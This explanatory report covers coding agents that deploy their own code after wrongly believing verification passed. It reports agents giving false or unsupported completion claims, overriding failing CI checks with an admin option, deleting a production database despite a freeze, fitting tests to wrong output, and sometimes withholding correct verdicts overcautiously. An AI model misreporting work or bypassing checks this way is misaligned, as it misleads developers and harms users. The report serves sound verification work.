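# When an AI agent ships its own code on a mistaken belief that the checks passed

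## What happens when an agent builds, checks and ships its own code

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Some coding agents also have permission to ship software, which means putting it into production, where real users or other systems depend on it. Such an agent can take a change from a request to a running service without any person or separate program making a decision. If it wrongly concludes that its tests passed, it may ship something broken or unfinished and then tell the developer that all went well.

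AI writes the bulk of the code that most US technology companies ship each week, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026), an article on a New Relic survey. Most teams surveyed said they often ship this code without checking it line by line. New Relic sells monitoring software and relied on what engineering leaders told it, so the figures are better evidence that these practices are common than of exact proportions.

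How long agents work unattended is harder to measure in hours. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted the messages that developers wrote in 20,574 recorded sessions. The median was five per session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one with OpenAI's Codex. A related collection that the paper cites held more than 355,000 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or running a command) in 6,000 sessions, or nearly sixty per session. A session with one message may be short, but agents do most of their work between messages.

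### From the first edit to the final report

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web shop's checkout page and deploy the fix. The agent starts by reading and editing the source code. The model itself can only produce text, so it works on the files by writing requests to run commands. The software around the model, called the harness, runs each command and returns the output. When the edits look complete, the agent usually saves them as a commit, a snapshot of the source with its own identifier.

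Production servers often run a build (or artifact), which a build tool makes by compiling or packaging the source the agent wrote. If the agent corrects a file after this step, the build on disk still contains the old version. Engineers can tell builds apart by their digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes when the contents change.

The preflight checks come next and must succeed before the build goes out. For the shop, these might be automated tests of the payment logic, a type check to look for places where the code passes the wrong kind of data, and a trial start to see whether the packaged program runs. Each check is a command that returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. Zero conventionally means success. Many teams also have continuous integration (CI), a separate service that builds and tests each change automatically. An agent may wait for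 the CI result, or it may run the checks on the machine where it is working and rely on those results.

The agent then reads the output and decides whether to deploy. Some teams add a release gate at this point, which is a rule, enforced by software or a person, that blocks deployment until stated conditions are met. A gate that fails closed blocks deployment when a result is missing or unclear. It may require a receipt, which is a record of which check ran, on which digest, and with what result. The program that ran the check makes this record, not the agent. Without a gate, the agent can deploy by issuing one more command.

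That command copies the build to the production servers and starts it. A cautious team begins with a canary release, which sends the new version to a small share of users while the team watches for faults. The team also keeps an earlier working version so that it can restore that version to production, which is called a rollback. Finally, the agent writes its work report, its own account of what it did and established. In it, the agent states that the checkout fault is gone, the tests pass, and the new version is live.

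### Where a belief stands in for a result

The weak point is between the preflight checks and the deploy command. When a test run ends, the operating system records a definite result, such as exit status 1. The agent receives only the text that the harness passes on, which may be the full log or just its last lines, with or without the exit status. The log can also mislead, for example when a filter has removed the errors.

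The model processes this text along with the rest of the session, including the original request and its own earlier remarks about what it has just repaired, and then generates the next piece of text. If it writes "all checks pass, deploying now", that claim becomes part of the session and later steps rely on it. Nothing forces the agent to go back to the exit status, and the deploy command works whether or not the claim is true.

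In this report, an agent "believes" a check passed if it writes and acts as if the check had passed. Whether a language model has beliefs in any fuller sense doesn't matter when deciding about a release.

Sometimes an agent believes its code works without having checked it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a developer who asked an agent to deal with errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables. It inferred, without observing the result, that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them, and stated this to be so. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged. The routine was discarding every database instruction it received because each one began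 with a comment.

In other cases the agent runs real checks but concludes more from them than they support. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) retells an example from Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing and faults) for its model Mythos 5. The agent had changed a workflow for revenue reporting. It ran four checks, including a type check and a simulation of the permission rules, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", but none of the checks ran the workflow. The user ran it straight away, and it stopped with an error. If the agent had been allowed to release the workflow itself, the user would have run it only after the release, if at all.

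### The failure defined

This failure occurs only when an agent believes that its verification succeeded, the belief is false or unsupported by the session's records, and the agent ships the build because of that belief. The agent is relying on a false pass, meaning a check that it believes passed although the check failed, did not run, or ran on something other than the build in question.

An agent can easily run a check on the wrong files and get a result that is accurate only for those files. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a script the developer wrote to stop agents from uploading changes without a "permit" file. The script inspected the files in the working folder instead of the ones the agent was uploading, so a permit could pass on the agent's machine and then fail in CI.

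A belief is false if the records contradict it and unsupported if they merely fail to establish it. Yang and colleagues point out that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim untrue. A build whose tests never ran may work, but shipping it still falls under the definition, because the agent would have shipped a broken build too.

Published accounts that follow a single agent from a false preflight pass to deploying its own code are hard to find. The closest case comes from the same collection by Yang and colleagues. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The agent was wrong about the state of production after the release, not about the preflight checks. The effect was comparatively mild because the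 old version stayed in service, although the developer had been told the fix was live. If the agent had made the same mistake one step earlier, by relying on a test result from an older commit, it would have shipped an unchecked build to users.

Two further accounts contain part of the pattern. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, from the newsletter pushtoprod, describes an agent that reached its turn limit while implementing a feature. The author resumed the task, and the agent finished and reported success. A code review then showed that the branch, the separate line of changes where the agent was supposed to be working, was empty. The agent mistakenly believed it had done the work, but the review caught the error before any release.

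In the other account, the test result was apparently sound. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's redesign of some web pages. The code compiled, and 543 tests passed and none failed. Meiklejohn looked at the screenshots, found them fine and merged the change. On the deployed site, the large image at the top was a black rectangle, visitors could not click the cards on the index page, and half the page did not match the design. A person approved this release, and the mistake was assuming that the pages worked because the tests passed.

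### Three failures that look similar

An agent that has registered a failed test but writes that the tests passed is knowingly misreporting. An agent that misread the log can write the same false sentence, so the developer needs evidence of what the agent had registered when it wrote the sentence to tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues define unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. Their definition does not depend on intent, so their cases may include both kinds.

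Deliberately skipping a check is a different case, because the agent may have no false belief about it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, found that an agent, once told that something was broken in production, used an administrator's option to override failing CI checks and merged changes before the tests had passed. It can be hard to tell a deliberate skip from a mistake. In the revenue workflow above, Mythos 5 could have run the application but didn't. It admitted this when the user came back with the error, but the admission does not show whether it knowingly skipped the run or thought the offline checks were enough.

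The best-known accidents with coding agents mostly involve destroyed data. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, despite orders to touch nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The agent's statement about the rollback was a confident but false claim about the state of a system, which is close to the subject of this report. The deletion was a different kind of failure, because the command did its damage regardless of any test result.

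A disputed case of the same type involves Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that the Financial Times cited an anonymous source who said a Kiro agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that there had been a single outage affecting one service in one region, and blamed misconfigured access controls. It neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Tighter limits on what an agent may delete would help against accidents like these, but they do little when an agent ships code on a false pass, because it then issues only commands it has permission to issue.

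### One agent in every role

In a conventional team, one developer writes the change, CI tests it, a colleague reviews it and someone releases it. The developer may misread a test log, but the reviewer can still see the failed CI run. If one agent does all these jobs, a single misreading can carry through every stage. The agent deploys the code and reports that the tests passed because it believes they did. A developer who reads that report to catch mistakes is relying on an account from the same session, which repeats the error.

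Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions and that the agent's work report often becomes the main account of what changed. Agents that resume a long task in a new session also depend on records of the earlier work. An agent can therefore start from a wrong "tests pass" in a progress note without ever having had the original test output.

Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports fewer false claims of completion than with previous models. It also says that in Anthropic's daily work the model still exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and the system card gives no specific examples to support it.

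An agent may also monitor the release after deployment. In another episode from *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, Mythos 5 was monitoring a production release. Six minutes after the release went live, it reported that everything was healthy, but it had checked only one type of error and missed many others. When the incident came to light, the agent estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests had been affected; the true figure was roughly a million. It also linked an unrelated alert to the release, although the alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the release began. The user asked whether the timing fitted. By the agent's count, this was the third time in the review that such a question had exposed a real error.

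## Deciding whether a check really passed

When an agent writes "all checks pass", a developer can test the claim with five questions. Did the check start? Did it reach the code in question? What was the result? Did the agent read the whole output? Which version did the check run on? It helps to ask them in this order, because a check that never started has no result, and a result means little if the check didn't reach the code the agent changed. Most false passes leave a trace in the session's record of commands, outputs and exit statuses.

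### An invented example

In this invented case, an agent has fixed the checkout page of a web shop and is about to deploy the fix. The shop's preflight script runs four steps: a type check, the unit tests (small tests of single functions), the build and a trial start. It stops at the first failure and returns exit status 1.

The full log is long, and a model can process only a limited amount of text, so the agent sends the log through a filter. In a shell, the program that runs typed commands, a vertical bar passes the output of the command on its left to the command on its right. This agent uses `grep`, which keeps only the lines that contain certain words:

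```
$ ./preflight.sh 2>&1 | grep -E "ok|passed"
[1/4] type check: ok
[2/4] unit tests: 212 passed
exit status: 0

$ ./deploy.sh dist/
uploaded 38 files, service restarted
exit status: 0
```

That is everything the agent saw. The log without the filter, shortened here, ended differently:

```
[1/4] type check: ok
[2/4] unit tests: 212 passed
[3/4] build: emptying dist/, writing server files
[3/4] build: writing browser files
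ERROR: out of memory
preflight stopped at step 3 of 4
exit status: 1
```

The zero in the first listing came from `grep`, which returns zero whenever it finds a matching line. GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, a page of the Bash shell manual, states that a pipeline takes the exit status of its last command. The preflight script returned 1, but the shell didn't pass that on. The build tool had already emptied the `dist` folder and written half of the new files into it, so the agent uploaded a shop with a working server and no code for the customer's browser. The trial start might have exposed the fault, but it was the fourth step and never ran.

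Every line the agent saw was accurate, but it could have noticed that only two of the four numbered steps appeared. It could also have checked `PIPESTATUS`, a list in which Bash keeps the exit status of every command in a pipeline, as Baeldung's Linux tutorial demonstrates. The list would have held "1 0" until the next command replaced it, so the agent would have had to read it before deploying.

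A shell setting called `pipefail` makes a pipeline return a failure if any command in it fails. With that setting on, the first command in the example returns 1. However, *Add set -o pipefail*, a proposal to the Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, notes that several basic shells lacked the setting at the time. The setting also suits only pipelines in which every command should return zero, and `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, even when that is the desired result. A safer habit is to write the full log to a file, read the script's own exit status, and filter the file afterwards.

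### Did the check start?

A check may never start because the tool isn't installed, the command names the wrong path, or an earlier step ended the job. If a shell can't find a program, it prints "command not found" and returns exit status 127, which is easy to spot unless a filter hides it. If the agent never issued the command, there is no output, and a developer can find the gap only by comparing the required checks with the commands in the session.

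*The Brilliant Developer, Unreliable Operator* (2026), a developer's account of 48 days with a coding agent, describes the agent translating a Python library into four other languages. For the Go version, the agent had to run the test suite, a linter (which looks for style faults and likely errors), a vulnerability scanner and a coverage check (which measures how much of the code the tests execute). Two of the four tools were missing from the machine. The agent ran the other two, declared that validation had passed, and moved on.

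The developer thinks the agent knew the rule and did less than it required. The account does not include the session log, so the agent may instead have lost track of the missing tools. Either way, the claim "Validation passed" was unsupported. The developer later wrote a single script that runs all the tools or fails, and reports that the problem stopped.

A helper script can also wrongly report that checks passed. Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud tested one such script by removing `npm`, the program it needed to run JavaScript tests (*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, 2026). The script could then report "all tests clean" without running any tests. Because Gao removed `npm` on purpose, the result shows that the script can fail this way, but not how often a missing `npm` causes trouble in practice.

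CI can also hide a check that never starts. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe an audit of their own software for controlling agents, carried out by two commercial coding agents. One pipeline ran its tests before its type check, and a failing step ended the job. The type check had never run, and type errors had accumulated while every job showed green. The list of completed steps inside the job would have revealed this. *Bounded Loops* recommends running the lightweight type check first.

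### Did it reach the code in question?

A test program can start normally and still test nothing. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when this happens. The study used a Python project whose instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of each session, gave a command for running one group of tests. The maintainers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 without updating the command. The researchers planted bugs in the code and asked two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. Each run had the outdated command, a corrected one, or none.

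With the outdated command, the test program looked for a folder that no longer existed, ran no tests and ended with an error. The agents had piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first lines, so the shell returned the exit code of `tail` or `head`, which was zero, as in the invented example. This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. The first check after the fix ran no tests in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected one.

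Most of these agents noticed the mistake in time. All 40 Sonnet runs and 36 of the 38 Haiku runs that had used the old path went on to run real tests, typically within two calls, and the agents fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. They probably noticed because the output still showed the problem. In every Sonnet run, the first empty call printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. A masked exit status is much less dangerous if the agent can still read the error message. In 16 of the 38 Haiku runs, the agent also discarded that message by adding `2>/dev/null`.

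The task in the experiment was only to fix a bug, but an agent with permission to deploy could have shipped the fix right after the empty check, before it ran the real tests. The recovery also didn't help the next session, because no agent corrected the instruction file in any of the full study's 732 runs, which covered two further projects.

Skipped tests cause a similar gap, because test programs usually don't count them as failures and still return zero. *The Brilliant Developer, Unreliable Operator* describes a Python library that looked for a login cookie under an exact name, although the server added a random ending to that name. A test that would have caught the bug was disabled. The agent copied both the bug and the disabled test into all the translations of the library, with a comment that called the skip a "known limitation". The bug lasted 20 days, even though test programs normally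 print the number of skipped tests next to the number passed.

An agent's edit can also break the test program. Gao found two examples while testing small open models on known bugs. One was in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent edited a function that runs Django's commands and used a name that the file had never imported. Django's test runner calls that function before it runs any tests, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites. Gao records such a result as UNKNOWN, because the tests neither passed nor failed. The agent still claimed that it had fixed the bug.

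To find out what the tests would have shown, Gao put the original function back while the test runner started, then restored the agent's version before the tests began. Both target tests ran and failed. A different model broke the startup in a similar way in three other attempts at the same bug, but it did not claim success in any of them.

In the other example, an agent was repairing pytest, a common test program for Python, and pytest had to test its own repair. The edit deleted the line that returned a neighbouring function's result. Pytest needs that function to start, so all four final checks came back UNKNOWN. When Gao restored that line and kept the agent's other change, three control tests passed but the test for the original bug failed, so the damage to pytest had been hiding an unsuccessful repair. This agent didn't claim to have finished either, so only one of these five attempts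 ended in a false claim.

A crash before the first test is easy to recognise in a full log. *EnvPilot* (2026), a study of an agent that sets up computers to run a project's software, does not count a test run if the agent never called the test command, or if the test program found no tests or crashed without a final summary. A complete run with ordinary test failures does count, because the rules are meant to check only whether the environment works. A release gate also needs to distinguish runs that don't count from runs with test failures, though it must block the release in both cases.

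### What was its verdict?

When a check finishes, its exit status normally shows whether it passed, but occasionally the status is wrong. Gao examined a known fault in an older version of Catch2, a testing framework for C++. An unexpected error in the tested code normally produced exit status 1, but with a display option that also lists successful checks, the same error produced 0, which indicates a pass. The corrected version returned 1 with or without the option. An agent that turned on the option to get more detail would have received a passing status for a failed check, and only the text of the log could have revealed the failure.

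More often, the status is correct but nobody uses it. Bhardwaj and his co-authors found a release test that stored the exit status of the program it was testing but never checked it. Instead, the test read one section of the program's output and checked whether everything listed there was on a list of expected items. If the program crashed, it printed nothing, so the test found no unexpected items and passed. The repaired test fails when they run it on a deliberately broken program, which is a simple way to find out whether a check can fail. Adding `|| true` to the end of a shell command also discards its status, because the shell then returns zero regardless of the outcome.

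An agent can also continue after a command fails as though it had worked. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. As Vanlightly retells it, Gupta asked the agent to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and began moving files to the nonexistent folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because a move command may treat a missing folder as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before it.

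The agent did run a check afterwards. It listed the original folder, found it empty, and declared this stage complete. But that folder would be empty whether the files had been moved elsewhere or lost. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened, as would the result of the first command. Gupta wasn't releasing software, and because he has since deleted his post, this account relies on retellings. Still, the case shows how one misread result can shape the next check, because the agent looked only for signs that the move had finished.

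An agent may also see a failure and explain it away. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents extend a feature over several stages. Failing tests remained at the end of 367 stages, and in 321 of those the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Some failures really are old, so these statements were not necessarily all wrong. A developer can usually find out by running the same test on the commit from before the agent's change. If the test passes there, the failure is new. If the agent called the failure old without making that comparison, it was guessing, and a gate that fails closed should treat the check as failed.

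### Did the agent read the whole output?

Filters cause trouble even when they preserve the exit status, because the agent reads only the part of the result they let through. In one conversation collected by Yang and colleagues, the agent kept only the lines containing "Checked" from the output of Biome, a linter for web code. This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The build and a check of the translated texts had also succeeded, and the agent reported "All clean."

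The line shows that Biome checked 236 files and changed none. Biome can print "No fixes applied" along with a list of errors, so the summary is easy to misread as "nothing needed fixing". A later run found a small formatting error, but the same filter would also have removed a serious one from the output. Yang and colleagues suggest placing the original line next to the claim in the work report, so that readers can see how little the line establishes.

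A log can also stop partway through because of a crash, a time limit, or a harness that shortens long output before the model receives it. If the log shows only passes up to that point, an agent can easily assume that the whole run passed. One rule in *EnvPilot* rejects any run whose log ends in the middle of a test without a final tally.

The best evidence that an agent saw only part of a check's output is the command it ran. A reviewer can search the session for `grep`, `head`, `tail` and `2>/dev/null` next to the names of the checks. Filtering is reasonable because build logs are long, but a claim that nothing went wrong needs either the complete output or the exit status of the check rather than the filter.

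### Which version did the check run on?

Even if everything so far is in order, a pass can still be false if the check ran on a different version from the one the agent ships. The simplest cause is an edit made after the tests, and another is an old build. In the invented example, the build tool emptied the folder before it failed. If it had failed before emptying the folder, the agent would have deployed last week's complete build of the shop. The site would have worked and passed any health check, but it would have lacked the checkout repair.

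Something similar happened in the "deployed and healthy" case from Yang and colleagues, where the healthy result was for an older commit. The agent could have caught the mistake by comparing two identifiers it already had. The mistake would have been harder to catch if the health check hadn't included an identifier, because an old process responds to such a check just as well as a new one.

In another of their cases, an agent repaired a release procedure and said that the fix was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge one branch of changes into the project's main code. The agent had pushed (sent) the fix to that branch in the shared repository, but the maintainers had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merged code did not contain it. The mistake is easy to understand because the branch name was the same before and after the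 merge, but the times of the merge and the commit were enough to expose it. In both conversations, the agent admitted its error after the user challenged it. Similar errors may go unnoticed when the old version works well enough that nobody has a reason to ask.

Files can change while a check is running. *Bounded Loops* describes an audit in which two agents were told to review the code and change nothing, but one of them edited three source files. The other was reading the same folder and recorded that its earlier line counts no longer matched. Neither set of findings was reliable for that period, and each auditor now gets a separate copy of the code. The same could happen during a ten-minute test run if the agent keeps editing. Comparing digests of the source from before and after the run would reveal the change.

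The commit identifier covers only the source code, so a build needs its own digest. If the agent tests the source and then packages it, the tests can't detect a fault that the packaging introduces. The deploy record should contain the same build digest as the trial-start record. If the digests differ or either is missing, the developer can't tell whether the check applies to the deployed build.

### From the facts to the verdict

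Gao proposes a format for recording the evidence from a check so that these gaps are visible. Each item has five parts, filled in below for the invented preflight run.

| Part | What it records | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The digest of the source that the check ran on | The digest of the repaired checkout code |
| Check | Which check ran | The preflight script |
| Phase | How far the run got | Stopped during the build, step 3 of 4 |
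| Operation | The behaviour that the claim is about | The packaged shop starts and serves the checkout page |
| Witness | The recorded observation that the behaviour occurred | None, because the trial start never ran |

Nobody can reasonably write "all checks pass" when the last entry is empty. Gao treats the list as a convention for keeping accounts, not as a new file format. The list doesn't specify who fills in the entries, and an agent that has misread a log will fill them in wrongly, which is why to have the check runner write receipts. The witness also needs care, since in one of Gao's repairs a passing test had observed the right event, but the wrong operation had produced it.

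A model can state the facts about a check correctly and still not give the right verdict. In one experiment, Gao gave models stored records of 25 checks from 13 programming tasks and asked them to state the facts and then give a verdict. Under one set of conditions, the open model Qwen3 stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it declined to give a verdict that the facts supported.

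Those eight errors were overcautious and would have held up a good build. They show that a model can read a result correctly and still misjudge it, but they are not evidence that a model turns a recorded failure into a pass. Another of Gao's experiments found the reverse. All 122 verdicts that the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts and 11 more claimed a wider scope than the evidence allowed. A developer who checked only the verdicts would have missed these problems.

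Gao is the study's only author, and the repair attempts used two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. Gao picked tasks that suited the mechanisms under study and made many of the diagnoses after the results were known, so the study doesn't estimate how often agents break their own test runner or misjudge a correct record. The models that companies now allow to deploy code may also do better. For a plain preflight, though, the last step doesn't need a model, because a few lines of ordinary code can confirm a pass once the record has the right digest, a completed run and an exit status of zero from the check itself.

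## Deciding whether a passing check shows the build is finished

Even when a check has really passed, the developer has to decide whether the agent did what was asked. A passing test shows that part of the program gave the results the test's author expected on a few chosen inputs, but a request often involves several parts of the program and conditions that no test covers.

Yang and colleagues describe an example in which a developer wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain on a web page. The agent changed one form and the server code behind it, the build succeeded, and the agent reported "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes. A successful build shows only that the tools could package the code, so this one would very probably have succeeded even if the agent had added no dropdown at all.

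### From the request to the checks

A developer can find such gaps by starting from the request instead of from the list of passed checks:

1. Write down each thing the request asks for, as a statement that could turn out to be false.
2. For each item, find a check that would fail if the agent had left that item out.
3. Mark every item without such a check as unverified.

For the dropdown, the first step gives three items, because users can enter a domain in three places. The build checks none of them, so all three are unverified. They may work, but somebody has to open the page and look, or decide to ship without knowing.

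The list is most useful if it is written before the code, because the agent then can't fit it to what it happened to build. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes such a document, called a Verification Contract. For each requirement, the contract states what must be true and what evidence would show it. A person approves the contract before the agent starts. Unclear points in the request go into the contract as open questions, so the agent doesn't settle them silently.

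After the checks have run, a report gives each requirement a status: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In Sion and April's made-up example, retrying a payment must never charge the customer twice. The report marks this requirement as violated and records that a payment timed out, the customer tried again and the system stored two transactions. It marks retries that reach several servers at once as not verified, because the test setup couldn't produce them. Sion and April didn't test the contract or the report in their experiment, so nobody yet knows how much either improves release decisions.

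The second step is the hard one. The developer can test a match by removing only the part of the change that delivers one item. If the check still passes, it is not evidence that the item was delivered. Mutation testing automates this by making many slightly faulty versions of a program and counting how many fail the tests.

### Three more passes on unfinished work

In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to bring a contributor's pull request up to date. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The pull request still showed conflicts because it tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. When the user objected, the agent tried another branch name, again in the wrong repository, before it found the fork. The tests were relevant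 to the quality of the merged code, but they could not show whether the agent had pushed it to the right branch.

A third agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the coding tool OpenCode started. The agent tested the plugin alone, with a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin normally communicates with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung again. The test had used none of OpenCode's real services, so it couldn't rule out a fault in how the plugin worked with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with the mock client, and that starting it in OpenCode still had to be checked.

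The last case is harder to spot because the tests were about the right subject. A database change had to give a table the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether it was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests compared the indexes and passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." However, if a table already had a composite key (a key made of several columns), the code stopped before restoring the table's missing indexes. Neither test covered such a table.

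For each of the four requests, there is a check that would have failed:

| What the developer asked for | What passed | A check that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| A dropdown for the domain | The build | Open the form and both of the other controls, and look for a dropdown in each |
| An updated pull request | 225 tests of the merged code | Compare the newest commit on the pull request with the merge commit |
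| A plugin that starts without hanging | A start with a mock client | Start OpenCode with the plugin installed |
| The same indexes on all tables | Two index tests | Run the change on a table that has a composite key and no indexes |

Three of these checks take a minute or two and need no knowledge of the code. The fourth requires someone to think of the composite key, and a developer who hasn't read the code may not. Yang and colleagues found their cases by looking for exchanges where a user objected and the agent then conceded, so their collection leaves out incomplete work that nobody noticed.

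### The flush test that passed for the wrong reason

Sometimes a check appears to match the request exactly and still passes without the requested behaviour. Gao traced an example in Django. Django's commands print their messages through a wrapper around the real output stream. A stream may hold text back for a while before showing it, and a program calls `flush()` to send the text out immediately. The bug was that calling `flush()` on the wrapper had no effect on the stream underneath. Reduced to its essentials, the official test for the repair has four lines:

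```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Here `stdout` is the wrapper, and `underlying_flush` is a mock that replaces the real stream's flush and records each call. The last line passes if the mock has recorded at least one call.

The model Qwen3-Coder added a flush of the underlying stream to the end of the wrapper's `write()` instead of repairing the wrapper's `flush()`. The first line of the test now writes the text and flushes the stream, so the mock has already recorded a call. The second line, which performs the operation from the bug report, still does nothing. The third line writes and flushes again. The fourth line passes because the mock has recorded a call. The other official checks Gao had selected also passed, and the agent declared the bug fixed.

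Running the test before and after the patch wouldn't have exposed this, because the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code, as it also did with a correct repair by another model, Devstral. So a developer also has to ask whether anything other than the requested behaviour could have made the check pass.

Deleting an operation from a test can show whether the result depends on it. When Gao removed the second line, the test still passed with both Qwen's patch and Django's official repair, which Gao hadn't expected. With the official repair, Python appears to flush the wrapper when the program discards it, and the mock records this call like any other. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the second line works.

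Gao then wrote a test of `flush()` itself. It writes some text, clears the mock's record, calls `flush()` on the wrapper and requires that call to produce a new call to the stream. The official repair and Devstral's passed, but Qwen's failed because it flushed only when writing.

The patch had also broken support for output objects that can write but have no `flush()`, which Django had always accepted. The patched `write()` calls `flush()` every time, so it stops with an error on these objects. Devstral's repair first checks whether the stream can flush.

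A user on an ordinary terminal might not have noticed either fault, because text written through the wrapper now appears at once. This is a single example, since Qwen produced the same patch in both of its runs, but the weakness is in the test and would affect any agent that relied on it.

The broken output objects suggest adding to every list that whatever worked before must still work. The natural check is the project's whole existing test suite, not just the tests for the bug. In a pytest task, Qwen and Devstral made the same wrong edit to a function that looks up recorded warnings, so a search for warnings in general no longer found the more specific kinds. The two tests that the agents had to run passed, and both agents claimed success, but other existing tests failed. A full run can still miss broken behavior, though. None of the official checks that Gao ran on the flush patch used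 an output object without `flush()`.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

In the flush case, Django's developers had written the test. Often the agent writes its own, and then it can build the same misreading of the request into both the code and the test. Suppose a shop wants free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and the agent takes this to mean more than 50. Its code charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, and its test passes because it checks for that charge.

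Once the session contains the faulty code, a language model tends to derive the expected results from that code rather than from the request. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three collections of short Python tasks. They had the models write programs and kept the faulty ones that passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in a conversation where the faulty program appeared as its own earlier answer or in a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

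Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone found about 25%. Giving a model the description along with the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average over the code alone, which suggests that the models mostly followed the code when they were given it.

The usual signs of a thorough test suite didn't reveal the difference. With Claude Haiku 4.5, both sets of tests ran about 97% of the lines in the programs. When the researchers had the same model review and extend its tests, it wrote nearly twice as many, but these still found fewer faults than the tests written from the description. Many of the weaker tests ran the program on an input where it went wrong but didn't check for the right answer. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that wrong expected results explain the gap, though they didn't directly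 measure how many were wrong.

Several of these models are well behind the current ones, and even the better method missed three faults in four. With a stronger model, Sion and April found no shared misreading. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs were correct. But the agent's tests didn't cover everything. When Sion and April put 46 faults, one at a time, into correct versions of the services, the tests caught 85% of them on average.

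One of the missed faults concerned repeated payments. The specification said that the service must recognise a repeated payment request from the same user, even in a new login session. The agent programmed this correctly every time but never tested it. The missing test does no harm at release, but if a later edit breaks the rule, the tests will still pass and the next agent will take that as evidence that the payments work.

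A model's skill at programming is also a poor guide to the quality of its tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured the two separately in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. Claude Fable 5.1 programmed best of 15 models, with 87% of its programs correct, but only about half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

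### How 249 wrong programs got past their authors' checks

The same study contains the most detailed account of how agents' own checks fail. Its 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, a method for calculating how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A finite element program can run without crashing and still print plausible numbers that are wrong. Six models, each with two different harnesses, worked on the tasks as agents that could run and revise their code. They submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them (about 27%) failed an independent evaluation.

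In none of the 249 cases had the agent skipped checking altogether. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the faults in the agents' checking into six categories, and one case could belong to several:

| Fault in the agent's checking | Cases | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
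| The agent took general properties as proof of correct numbers | 175 | 70.3% | The agent accepted a program because a matrix was symmetric, as it should be |
| The tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program | 71 | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
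| The agent changed the program after the last test | 15 | 6.0% | An untested late edit produced an impossible negative value |
| The tests allowed too large an error | 11 | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would have passed |

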